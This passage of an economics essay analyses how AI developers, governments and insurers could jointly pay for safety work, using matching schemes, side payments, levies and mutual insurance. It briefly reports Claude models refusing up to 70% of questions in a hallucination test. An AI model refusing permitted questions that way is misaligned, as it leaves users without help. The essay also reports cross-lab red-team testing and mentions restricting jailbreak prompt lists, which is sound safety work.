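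A funder can specify much of the work in a contract without owning the results. For example, it can pay for twelve evaluators or $50 million of safety spending and check that it got them. Ownership matters mainly for effort that nobody can specify or measure. If the party that values safety work most should control it, then perhaps neither company should, because third parties get half of the benefit in the main example. A government or an independent non-profit could hold the rights for those third parties and publish the results, provided that the recipient still has enough reason to do good work.

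### Know-how that nobody can write down

Owning the results gives the funder less than it expects if the valuable part is knowledge that people haven't written down. For example, an evaluator may know that a certain warning is almost always a false alarm, or that an agent behaves oddly after running for six hours. Besley and Ghatak allow for this by assuming that a project loses part of the value of someone's work if that person leaves.

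In project B, the new tests are worth $5 million to the funder. Suppose $2 million of this comes from the written tests and $3 million from having the recipient's evaluators teach the funder's staff to run them. If the funder pays $4 million toward the project and receives only the written tests, it loses $2 million, even if it owns them outright. The contract should therefore require the recipient to provide a set number of weeks of training.

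Open publication also achieves less when developers need know-how of this kind to use the results. Anyone can read a published test, but the evaluators can't teach fifty developers at once. A funder that wants other developers to benefit may have to pay for training sessions as well as the research.

Teaching a rival can reveal more than either side intended, because people answer questions that a document would not cover. Even so, the United States exchanged nuclear security techniques with China from 1994 to 1999 and with Russia from 1994 to 2005. Two AI developers could similarly agree on topics in advance and hold the training away from the recipient's unreleased models.

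### Results that expose weaknesses

Some results should stay restricted even if nobody wants to sell them. A list of prompts that get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent would help developers repair their models, but also help anyone trying to make one. Suppose publishing the list would bring other developers $8 million of benefit and cause $12 million of harm. Sharing it for free with only the developers who need it would achieve most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

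The companies can usually publish more after the repair. Software security researchers often tell a program's maker about a flaw privately and publish the details once users have had time to update. This works less well for open-weight models, because people who have already downloaded a flawed model can keep using it. In that case the companies could describe the general type of flaw and a method for preventing it, but keep the prompts that exploit it secret.

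The recipient could also hide embarrassing results by calling them dangerous, so somebody other than the two companies should decide what is too dangerous to publish. A government agency with the necessary expertise or an evaluator that both companies accept could do this.

### Findings that the funder would like to bury

A funder may have reasons to suppress a result. If the recipient's evaluators discover a flaw that all agents share, publishing it would hurt the funder's sales too. If the funder owns the finding, it can quietly fix its own agent and leave everyone else exposed. It could even buy a good safety method to keep competitors from using it.

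Joint ownership makes suppression easier if each company can block publication. Suppose the recipient would object to publishing 30% of the findings, and the funder would independently object to 30%. If the recipient alone decides, 70% are published. If both have to agree, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% are. If either may publish without the other's consent, 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% are. In practice the two companies will often object to the same findings, especially ones that make the whole industry look bad, so letting either publish may help less than in this example.

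The best time to agree on publication is before anyone knows the results, when neither company can tell which findings it will want to hide. The contract could require the evaluators to publish after 60 days unless the agreed outsider finds that publication would be dangerous. It could also bar both companies from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from doing this. The funder's final payment shouldn't depend on whether it likes the findings.

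## Having developers match each other's spending

Frontier developers gain from each other's safety work, so two of them could each be both funder and recipient. Under two-way matching, each developer first promises to add a certain amount for every dollar the other spends on safety. Then each decides how much to spend.

### Why matching can work in both directions

In the earlier neutrality example, two developers each had $60 million, put $20 million into shared safety tests and kept the other $40 million. Each is better off whenever the total spent on the tests multiplied by the money it has left rises. Without any promises, that product is 40 × 40 = 1,600.

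Now suppose each developer promises to add a dollar for every dollar the other puts in. Each dollar a developer puts in then buys $2 worth of tests. Each puts in $15 million and adds another $15 million to match the other. The tests get $60 million, each developer has $30 million left, and the product rises to 1,800 for both.

This is also the best level for the pair. Each developer pays 50 cents for another dollar's worth of tests, so it spends until those tests are worth only 50 cents to it. They are then worth a dollar to the two developers together, which satisfies Samuelson's rule if we count only their benefits.

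The top-ups don't have to be equal. If one developer adds *a* dollars to each of the other's dollars and the other adds *b*, a dollar's worth of tests costs them 1/(1 + *b*) and 1/(1 + *a*). Spending is at the best level for the pair when these two prices add up to one:

1/(1 + *a*) + 1/(1 + *b*) = 1.

Multiplying out gives 2 + *a* + *b* = 1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*, so *ab* = 1. The two top-ups have to multiply to one. (Economists call *a* and *b* matching rates. Here a matching rate is a share of the whole bill, so a dollar-for-dollar top-up is a rate of 50%.)

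Selfish developers have a reason to offer top-ups this large. Suppose each offers only 50 cents for every dollar the other puts in. A developer that puts in a dollar gets $1.50 worth of tests, paying 67 cents per dollar's worth. If it could get the other developer to put in one more dollar, it would get the same amount of tests for the 50-cent top-up, or 33 cents per dollar's worth. So it would rather raise its top-up than spend more directly. In general, paying through the top-up is cheaper when *ab* is below one, and both ways cost the same when *ab* equals one.

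*Pareto Improvements under Matching Mechanisms in a Public Good Economy* (Liu, 2014) traces the idea to Joel Guttman, who showed in 1978 that two identical players would reach full efficiency by matching each other's contributions. Danziger and Schnytzer extended the result in 1991 to any number of players and a wider range of preferences.

In the earlier example of Rome and Greece, only Rome offered a match, and Greece ended up worse off than if neither had promised anything. Liu proves more generally that, as long as both players are putting in money of their own, a player gains by raising its top-up and loses when the other player raises its top-up. A developer that receives an offer of matching should therefore make one in return.

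### Lindahl prices

The 50 cents that each developer pays is its Lindahl price, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. Shoppers who face the same price can buy different amounts, but everybody gets the same amount of a public good, so Lindahl proposed charging people different prices. The right prices make everyone want the same amount and add up to the full cost.

In the main example, safety work is worth 20 × ln(*s*) to the recipient and 30 × ln(*s*) to the funder. If the recipient pays 40 cents of every dollar, it wants total spending to be $50 million, where 20/*s* = 0.4. If the funder pays the other 60 cents, it also wants $50 million, where 30/*s* = 0.6. So the Lindahl prices are 40 cents for the recipient and 60 cents for the funder, and they pay $20 million and $30 million respectively.

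An official couldn't find these prices simply by asking each company how much it valued safety, because both would understate the figure to pay less.

### Varian's compensation mechanism

The economist Hal Varian devised a procedure, the compensation mechanism, that leads the two sides to name the right prices themselves. The procedure can cover spending by both sides, but it's easier to follow if only the recipient spends.

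The funder names a subsidy the recipient will get for each dollar it spends on safety. The recipient names a charge the funder will pay for each of those dollars. If the two figures differ, the recipient pays a fine. Then the recipient chooses how much to spend.

If both name 30 cents, the recipient will spend about $29 million, because that is where 20/*s* = 0.7. The next dollar of safety work is then worth $1.05 to the funder, which pays only 30 cents for it. The funder would do better to name a higher subsidy, since that brings more safety work without changing the recipient's figure, which sets the funder's charge. If both name 70 cents, the recipient will spend about $67 million, and the funder will be paying 70 cents for something worth 45 cents to it, so it would do better to name a lower subsidy. The recipient wants to name the same figure as the funder to avoid the fine, so the only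 figure that suits both is 60 cents, at which the recipient spends $50 million.

The companies need to know what safety is worth to each other, although whoever runs the scheme doesn't. The funder has to predict how the recipient's spending will respond to a subsidy, and the recipient has to predict what the funder will name. The funder's prediction is hard to make if it can't even find out the recipient's baseline. In a three-party version, a third developer that knows how much the first one's work helps the second can report the rate between them, and no fines are necessary. Frontier developers might know enough about one another's methods for this to work, but they probably don't know enough about one another's budgets.

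### Paying each other to cooperate

A simpler arrangement is possible when each developer faces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to run a long safety test before release. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this arrangement with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

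Running the test counts as cooperating here. If both developers run it, each gets 0. If neither does, each gets −1. If only one does, it gets −2 and the other gets 1. Each developer gains 1 by skipping the test, whatever the other does, so both skip it and end up with −1.

Before choosing, each developer promises to pay the other 1 if the other runs the test. If both run it, the payments cancel and each still gets 0. A developer that skips the test while the other runs it must pay out the 1 it gained, so it also gets 0. Both running the test is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone.

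With a promised payment of 1, though, a developer is indifferent between running the test and skipping it, so both could still skip. Raising the payment to 1.1 makes running the test the better choice whatever the other developer does. If the other runs it, a developer gets 0 by running it too and −0.1 by skipping. If the other skips, a developer gets −0.9 by running the test and −1 by skipping too. When both run the test, no money changes hands, so the larger promise costs them nothing.

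### Partners with unequal budgets

Dollar-for-dollar matching works well when two developers have $60 million each. Suppose instead that one has $70 million and the other $50 million. Without matching, the richer developer puts in $30 million and the poorer one $10 million, and the product is still 1,600 for both because of neutrality.

If they now promise to match each other dollar for dollar, the richer developer puts in $35 million and the poorer one has to match it. The poorer one chooses to add nothing beyond its match. This leaves it $15 million for everything else, and the product that measures its welfare falls from 1,600 to 1,050. Total spending on the tests is $70 million, more than the pair's best level of $60 million.

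Top-ups that fit the Lindahl prices would avoid the overspending. The richer developer would add $1.40 to each of the poorer one's dollars, and the poorer one would add 71 cents to each of the richer one's. The tests would get $60 million, the efficient amount for these two developers. But the poorer developer would now pay $25 million instead of $10 million, and its product would be 25 × 60 = 1,500, still less than without matching. Liu points out that earlier work had overlooked the possibility that such matching could leave a developer worse off. If the poorer developer foresees this, it won't take part.

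One way around the problem is to promise smaller top-ups. Liu proves that if both players would contribute without matching, some small pair of top-ups makes both better off. In this example, 10 cents per dollar is enough. It raises spending on the tests to $42.6 million and the product to about 1,648 for both developers. Small top-ups also require less knowledge, because each developer only has to predict how the other will respond to a slight change. But they raise spending by less than $3 million, when $20 million more would be best for the pair.

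The richer developer could also give the poorer one $10 million before matching begins. The two would then be equally rich, and dollar-for-dollar matching would raise the product to 1,800 for both. Without matching, the gift would change nothing, again because of neutrality.

With these preferences, a developer with less than half of its partner's money contributes nothing before matching, and Liu shows that no matching scheme without a gift can then make both better off. Suppose the budgets are $90 million and $30 million, so the richer developer pays for all $45 million of tests. If it offers to match the poorer one dollar for dollar, the poorer one contributes $6 million. The richer one adds $6 million but cuts its direct spending to $36 million, so total spending on tests rises by only $3 million. The poorer developer loses more by giving up $6 million than it gains from better tests.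 Liu also cites work by Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke showing that matching makes it harder to keep both sides contributing. Two-way matching therefore suits developers of similar size much better than a very large one and a start-up.

### Offers that undo a good deal

All of this assumes that developers can only promise to top up each other's spending. If they can make any binding offer, a good arrangement may be unstable. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows how this can happen even when everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing to write or enforce.

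In their example, two players can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. If each offers to pay the other 2 for contributing, both contribute and each has a net gain of 2. But the first player can do better by withdrawing its offer and instead promising to pay the second player 1.1 for every contribution either of them makes.

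| Who contributes | No offers | Each offers 2 | First player switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only the first | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only the second | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each pair is the first player's gain. After the switch, the first player would have to pay to contribute, so it won't. The second player knows this and contributes alone, because a gain of 0.1 is better than nothing. The first player then gains 2.9 instead of 2, while their combined gain falls from 4 to 3. The second player has the same incentive to switch, so the arrangement that gives each player 2 can't last.

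Jackson and Wilkie give a general test for two players, based on each player's "solo payoff", the most it could secure if it alone could make offers. An outcome can survive only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. In this example each solo payoff is 3, but the players can get at most 4 between them, so no efficient outcome survives. Different payoffs can reverse the result. In another prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Each solo payoff is again 3, but cooperation now gives each player exactly that, so it survives.

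Offers of payment can even prevent an efficient outcome that developers could have reached without them. Suppose two developers can carry out one of three joint projects, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first project is worth 2 to each. The second is worth 3 to one developer and nothing to the other, and the third reverses those payoffs. Without payments, they can settle on the first project, which has the largest total value. Once each can pay the other to switch, each has a solo payoff of 3, and they can no longer settle on the first project.

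The outlook is much better with three or more players. Jackson and Wilkie prove that every equilibrium of the original game then survives, and that the players can support any outcome that leaves all of them at least as well off as some equilibrium. This is because a player can commit itself to a course of action. For example, a developer might promise to pay each of its partners $100 million if it skips a safety test. If it had only one partner, that partner could cancel the promise by offering to pay the $100 million back, but if it had two, either one acting alone would have to pay back $200 million while receiving only $100 million. Two partners acting together could cancel the promise as easily as a single partner could, so a group of three in which two are close allies may behave more like a pair.

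Two developers can get the benefit of a third player by leaving deposits with an outsider, who returns them only if both keep their promises. They can also sign a contract that forbids further offers between them, as Jackson and Wilkie suggest. Companies with lawyers could easily do either, so the theory is mainly a reason to write the contract carefully rather than to avoid two-way matching.

### Small promises in several rounds

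Geffner and colleagues propose another solution. The players make their promises over several rounds, with a low limit on what each can promise per round. After each round they vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with the promises they have already made.

For example, two developers could run either their usual separate tests or a joint test. If both run their usual tests, neither gains or loses anything. If both choose the joint test, the first gains 10 and the second loses 3. If they make different choices, each loses 2. The second developer runs its usual tests whatever the first does, so the joint test never happens, although it would create a total gain of 7.

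If the first developer can make one unlimited offer, it will pay only 1. Once the first developer has chosen the joint test, the second loses 2 whether it joins (3 − 1) or refuses. The joint test can now happen, but the second developer is worse off than before anyone offered it money.

With a limit of 1 per round, the first developer can promise 1 in each of six rounds, which leaves it with a gain of 4 and the second developer with 3. If either departs from the plan, both go back to their usual tests, where each gets 0. The limit makes this threat believable because the usual tests are still an equilibrium after a single promise of 1. Without a limit, one large promise could change the game before the other side could react. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament, in which countries give up weapons a few at a time.

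Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some unusual cases, the players can reach any outcome with the largest possible total in this way, as long as it is better for everyone than an equilibrium they started from. But this only means that such a plan is stable once everybody expects it. The developers could instead settle on stopping at once, or disagree about how to divide the 7. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split. A plan that needs many rounds would also be hard to use for a test that has to happen before next month's release.

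### How people behave in the laboratory

Economists have tested several of these schemes on volunteers playing for small sums. *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence* (Guttman, 1986) found that a person's contributions tended to rise with other people's, which the matching theory predicts but the standard theory of public goods does not. Total contributions fell at first and later recovered.

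In *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Andreoni and Varian (1999) let each player offer to pay the other to cooperate. About a third of the players cooperated when they couldn't make offers. About two thirds did when they could, although in theory all of them should have.

In *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*, Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004) tested a situation closer to the one developers would face, because people chose how much to contribute. Thirty people played in fixed, anonymous pairs. Each had 50 points per round to divide between a shared activity and a private one. They played 20 ordinary rounds, then 20 in which each could first offer to subsidise the other's contributions. In theory, a pair should contribute 20 points in an ordinary round and 40, the efficient amount, with subsidies.

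| Rounds | Ordinary game | With mutual subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 35.7 | 37.1 |
| 6–10 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| 11–15 | 29.2 | 31.8 |
| 16–20 | 24.4 | 31.7 |
| Theory | 20 | 40 |

Subsidies made a statistically clear difference only in the last five rounds, when they closed a little less than half of the gap between ordinary contributions and the efficient level. People seem to start out generous with or without subsidies, and the subsidies mainly stop their generosity from fading. Bracht and colleagues report that players found the scheme hard to understand. A company with tens of millions of dollars at stake would study it longer than a volunteer earning about £10, so developers might get closer to the prediction.

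A simpler scheme, which rewards people who contribute more than the average of the others and charges those who contribute less, did better. Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter found in *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* that it produced large and immediate gains in many settings. In one of them, groups of four should in theory have contributed a total of 40 points without the scheme and 120 with it. When Bracht and colleagues tried the scheme on pairs, with a rate that should have led to contributions of 38 points, contributions were 52 at first and averaged 39 in the last five rounds.

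For two developers, this scheme has almost the same effect as dollar-for-dollar matching. If the one that spends less pays the other just under 50 cents for each dollar of the difference, an extra dollar of safety work costs either of them just over 50 cents. Whoever sets the rate needs to know only how many developers are taking part. But somebody has to collect the money from a developer that spends too little, whereas the courts alone can enforce two-way matching. The joint standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch could perhaps collect the payments, if its members agreed to be bound.

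### An exchange in kind

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged safety work with no money involved. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings that August. To make the tests possible, each relaxed some of its models' outer safeguards for the other's testers.

Anthropic's testers found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models in most of their simulations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI's testers found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. Each company learned something about the other's models that the other's own tests might have missed.

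Economically, this was a trade of one batch of testing for another. Neither company had to put a price on safety or disclose its spending, and each could see whether the other had done its part. But a one-off swap does little to encourage extra work. Two-way matching does more, because a developer that contributes more gets more in return. For example, OpenAI could promise Anthropic one week of its own evaluators' time for every week that Anthropic's evaluators spend on OpenAI's models, up to some limit. The agreement would have to require work of similar quality, since either company could otherwise send its least experienced staff.

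Tests on unreleased models would be more useful, because the developer could fix a fault before it hurt anyone, but they would show a rival what the developer planned to release. An evaluator that both companies trust could run the tests instead, although each company would then learn less from the other's methods.

If the two companies start swapping tests regularly, adding Google as a third partner should make the arrangement more stable, as long as no two of them side against the third.

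### The public's share

Even perfect two-way matching raises spending only to the level that is best for the two participating developers, which is $50 million in the main example. Raising it to the efficient level of $100 million would cost them another $50 million and bring them only 50 × ln(2) = $34.7 million in benefits, a net loss of $15.3 million.

Bringing in more developers would help a little. Suppose the other frontier developers get a fifth of the benefit that goes to third parties, or 10% of the total. If they joined and everyone matched at the right rates, spending would rise to $60 million. The remaining 40% of the benefit goes to people who don't build AI models. Their Lindahl price at the efficient level would be 40 cents of every dollar, which developers can't collect from them by making promises to each other.

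## Getting everyone who benefits to pay

In the main example, the two developers stop spending at $50 million because half of the benefit goes to third parties, who pay nothing. Each time another beneficiary starts paying, the group counts that beneficiary's share of the benefit too, so it will want to spend more.

### What one more payer adds

Suppose a government whose residents receive 25% of the total benefit joins the recipient and the funder in paying for the work. The next dollar is worth (20 + 30 + 25)/*s* to the three of them, so their joint gain is largest when spending is $75 million. The extra spending creates $15.5 million of value after costs. Raising spending further to the efficient level of $100 million would add only $3.8 million, so adding one large co-funder achieves most of the gain that the two companies were missing.

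The increase costs $25 million but is worth only 25 × ln(75/50) = $10.1 million to the government, so the government won't pay for all of it. The two companies together gain $20.3 million from the increase, so they will cover the rest if the government contributes at least $4.7 million.

The government also has to join the contract. If it just donated $25 million to the recipient's safety budget, the two companies would put in $25 million less of their own money.

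Some projects need only a small contribution. Project C, the method for detecting deception, needs $3 million from third parties to go ahead.

### Why each third party would rather stay out

Now suppose five third parties each get 10% of the benefit. The funder asks each for $5 million toward raising safety spending from $50 million to $100 million, and the two companies pay the other $25 million. Each third party gets 10 × ln(2) = $6.9 million of benefit, for a net gain of $1.9 million.

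A third party can do better by refusing to pay. The others still have 90% of the benefit between them, so they will still spend $90 million without it. Refusing saves it $5 million and loses it only $10 million × ln(100/90) = $1.05 million in benefit, and all five can make this calculation.

The two companies could lower the price for a third party and cover the rest themselves. The third party will pay at most what it would lose by staying out. The next table shows what happens if those who join always choose the spending level that is best for the group. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and gains are counted from spending of 50.

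| Third parties that join | Safety spending | Most that each will pay | The two companies pay | Benefit to the two companies | Their net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 70 | 1.5 | 16.9 | 16.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 80 | 1.3 | 26.0 | 23.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 90 | 1.2 | 35.3 | 29.4 | −5.9 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.1 | 44.7 | 34.7 | −10.1 |

The companies will sign up one third party and then stop, at $60 million. As the group grows, each member makes less difference to the total and so will pay less to belong.

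### A threat that is hard to believe

The companies could announce that the deal will go ahead only if all five join. A third party that refused would then save $5 million but lose the whole $6.9 million of benefit, so it would join.

But if one refuses anyway, the remaining four and the two companies can still gain $12.9 million between them by going to $90 million. They would lose that gain if they walked away to punish the holdout. The holdout knows this and expects them to make a new deal without it.

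Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, turned this problem into a general objection to the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can make and enforce voluntary agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. They point out that if the agreement is really voluntary, people can also decline to negotiate. In their simple model of a public good, each person first decides alone whether to take part, and then the participants bargain. The results range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient.

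The problem can be severe, as in a version of project C where 20 small developers would each get $900,000 of benefit from the method, and those who join split the missing $3 million equally. If exactly four join, each pays $750,000. None of them will leave, because the other three would get only $2.7 million of benefit between them and wouldn't pay $3 million for it. But the other 16 developers get the method for free, so everyone would prefer to be one of them.

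If the developers can't talk beforehand and all reason alike, each will join with a probability of about 5%, the point at which joining and staying out are equally attractive. The chance that at least four join is then less than 2%, so a project that would add $15 million almost never happens. Real developers can talk to each other and might pick four payers, but they would have to agree on which four.

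Dixit and Olson also found that even very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient outcome. A developer that expects the others to reach a deal without it has no reason to pay even a lawyer's bill to join the negotiations.

The number of parties matters too. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen found that negotiations between two players are efficient whether or not participation is voluntary. With more than two players and voluntary participation, every outcome their theory allows is inefficient in some situations. This is almost the reverse of what Jackson and Wilkie found, probably because Jackson and Wilkie's players make one-sided promises of payment instead of negotiating a contract. Paltseva and Ellingsen's result supports the advice to sign a proper contract when there are two developers, but suggests that a contract may not be enough when there are six.

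Charging for access doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) looks at goods that non-payers can be kept from using, such as a licensed method. Some people may still gain by letting others pay for the work and then negotiating access to the result.

For example, project C might be worth $2.4 million to each of five large developers, and the funder might ask each for $600,000 in advance. Once the method exists, letting in another user costs the funder nothing, so a latecomer might bargain the fee down to $500,000. If all five wait, the funder can expect only $2.5 million in fees, which is $500,000 too little. Nobody then develops the method, and each developer loses a $2.4 million benefit because it hoped to save $100,000.

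### Refunds, top-ups and levies

One remedy is to refund everybody if the total falls short of a target. Payers then don't risk funding half a project, and if the target requires all five third parties to pay, each knows the deal will fail without its contribution. An outsider can hold the money in the meantime. The threat to cancel is more believable if the contract bars members from signing a smaller deal for, say, three years.

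Such a deal is fragile, though. If each third party has a 10% chance of refusing for reasons of its own, such as a new chief executive who dislikes the scheme, all five will join only 59% of the time. If the deal required only four of the five, it would go ahead 92% of the time, but then each would hope to be the one that doesn't have to pay.

A government could instead pay half of every dollar of safety spending above $50 million. Another dollar would then cost the two companies 50 cents, so they would keep spending until their benefit from another dollar, 50/*s*, fell to 0.5, at the efficient level of $100 million. The government would pay $25 million, and third parties would gain $34.7 million without anyone having to persuade them to join.

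The government will find this worthwhile if its own residents get at least 72% of the gain to third parties. A smaller country would need other governments to contribute, and they could free-ride on one another as companies do.

A top-up also reinforces the private funders' existing preferences. If the government offered 30% of the cost of any of the five invented projects, the companies would fund C, because their share of the cost would fall to the $7 million that C is worth to them. But the government would also pay $3 million toward each of the other four, which the companies would have funded anyway. One of those four, the system that drives fraudsters to smaller developers, does more harm than good. The government should therefore offer the money only for work that the companies will publish, or choose the projects itself.

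A compulsory levy deals with free-riding directly. If the law makes each of the five third parties pay $5 million, each is still $1.9 million better off than at a budget of $50 million. Setting the right amount for each party is difficult. One whose real share of the benefit is 5% would get only $3.5 million in return for its $5 million. A levy on revenue or computing power would be easier to collect, but it would only roughly match each payer's benefit.

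A flat levy also gives companies no reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* criticises the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund for this. The fund compensates victims and gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one. According to the paper, such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation. A levy that paid for safety research would be somewhat better because it would prevent some accidents, but it still wouldn't charge careless companies more.

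The government can also make developers pay for safety work on their own models. On November 18, California's governor released recommendations that would require companies to undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The White House accord is voluntary, but its signatories agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

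If developers pay for these tests and audits, the money will reach safety work inside their companies, which most existing research funds don't support. But each company would be paying for checks on itself. It would still have little reason to pay for a method that mostly helps others, so project C wouldn't get done.

### Insurance that pays for research

Compulsory insurance could pool money for research without a separate research fund. An insurer that covers every frontier developer pays for an accident no matter which developer causes it. Suppose a safety method costs $10 million and would lower expected claims by $3 million at each of five developers. No developer would buy it alone, but their shared insurer would save $15 million in expected claims.

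This works much less well if insurers compete. After one insurer pays for the method, another can offer the same developers a lower premium because they are now safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies in which monopoly insurers did more to prevent losses. It also notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutual insurers, which their customers own. A mutual's customers have less reason to cheat it, and they keep the savings from successful research.

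The paper therefore proposes a law that would require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only against specific catastrophic risks, but each would need at least $2 billion of cover. They couldn't get it from their own insurance subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer that much, so the developers would have to set up a mutual. If they didn't, regulators could force existing insurers to cover them jointly. Either way, one insurer would almost certainly cover all of them, and the law would in effect make them take part in a joint venture on safety research.

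The cover would be expensive. Insurers suggested to Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million. Most of that would go toward possible claims, and the insurer would decide how much to spend on research.

The insurer wouldn't choose research by total benefit, because it gains only from lower claims. If its coverage limit is $2 billion, an accident that does $2 trillion of damage costs it no more than one that does $2 billion. Insurance also does little about harms spread thinly over many people or hard to trace to a company, since victims rarely win such cases. Trout concedes that insurers won't fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' current products. He expects them to pay for tests of dangerous abilities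 and for ways of controlling untrusted AI agents.

A negligence rule could even give the insurer a reason to oppose safety research. Under such a rule, courts in practice compare a company's conduct with what is usual in its industry. If a new safety method raised that standard, every developer that hadn't adopted it could become liable, and the insurer would have to pay. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

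Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can estimate how risky a particular AI developer is, since insurers have struggled to do this for cyberattacks. Trout replies that an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain safeguards, even if it can't put an exact price on the risk. His reply is reasonable for simple safeguards, but the insurer must know which ones work. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund his paper.

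### What reactor operators pay for together

The closest existing model for a mutual of AI developers is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American reactor operators set it up after Three Mile Island to protect their shared reputation, and they pay for it as members.

INPO inspects its members' plants, does research, collects good practices and gives operators report cards with recommendations. It relies mainly on peer pressure, but it can be ruthless. It once brought about the firing of two top executives at a plant owner by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

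Insurance gives operators another reason to belong to INPO. The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. In the five-party example, a third party gains $3.95 million by staying out, so an industry body could keep it in by offering members another benefit worth at least that much. Insurance is easily worth more than that to a company with a reactor, but an AI developer can do without such a policy unless the law requires one.

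INPO also depends on the government. The federal regulator can revoke a licence when peer pressure fails, and scholars have argued that the constant threat of tighter rules keeps the industry's self-regulation working. It is also uncertain how much of the industry's good record comes from INPO. Before Three Mile Island, operators already had liability insurance from an insurer that seems to have made real efforts to monitor them, but this did not prevent the accident.

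The shared interest in a good reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that built the reactor, damning information about both started to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement to stop the bad publicity, and the case ended abruptly. An AI safety body that developers pay for could be similarly tempted to suppress bad news about a member.

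Still, INPO is a rare case of companies jointly paying for safety work inside one another's facilities. Reactor operators could agree to this more easily than AI developers could, because most operators weren't competing for the same customers. An operator that let in inspectors from the industry had less to fear than OpenAI would if it let in Anthropic's engineers.

### Two research funds

AI developers already pay into shared research funds, but the sums are small. Britain's AI Security Institute runs one such fund, the Alignment Project, which had over £27 million as of February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charities, and public bodies in Britain,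 Canada and Australia. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the project's money. If its contribution persuaded the others to pay, each pound it gave funded almost £5 of research, and OpenAI would come out ahead if it captured just over a fifth of the benefit. But the project began in 2025, and many of the others would probably have paid without OpenAI. In that case, each pound it gave funded only £1 of research. A purely selfish OpenAI would have had little reason to pay for that, so it may also have wanted a good reputation or cared about the public benefit.

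An expert advisory board leads the project. Five of its seven listed members are academics, one runs Redwood Research, and one works at Google DeepMind. People with no AI product to sell have little reason to favour the projects that would help OpenAI most, so the board should be much better than a single company at directing money by total benefit. OpenAI's vice president of research, Mia Glaese, said that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions, and that the contribution complements OpenAI's own alignment work. That is a good argument for independent researchers, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to staying out of the choice of projects.

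The AI Safety Fund is similar but smaller, at a little over $10 million. Its reviewers should also help keep the payers' interests out of funding decisions. But whoever sets the topics can influence what gets funded before any reviewer sees a proposal. For example, if the payers never asked for work on preventing small developers' accidents, researchers might never submit the best proposals on that subject.

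Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion in its arrangement with Accenture, roughly a hundred times what the AI Safety Fund has raised. One would expect such a difference when a company pays mostly for work that benefits itself.

Both funds mainly support independent researchers. Their grants are therefore unlikely to free up a developer's cash for capability research, but they also rarely pay for work on unreleased models.

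A fund could get around this by paying for evaluators inside several developers and having its own board choose the projects and decide what to publish. A recipient would probably trust a public institute more than a competitor. The fund would still have to check that the developers didn't cut their own safety staff in response.

The British government can afford to try this. In October it announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, but the institute also tests powerful models before release, so the project may get little of the new money.

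### A standards body with three members

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could in principle collect money from the whole industry. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. By early December 2026 the companies had apparently not announced a launch.

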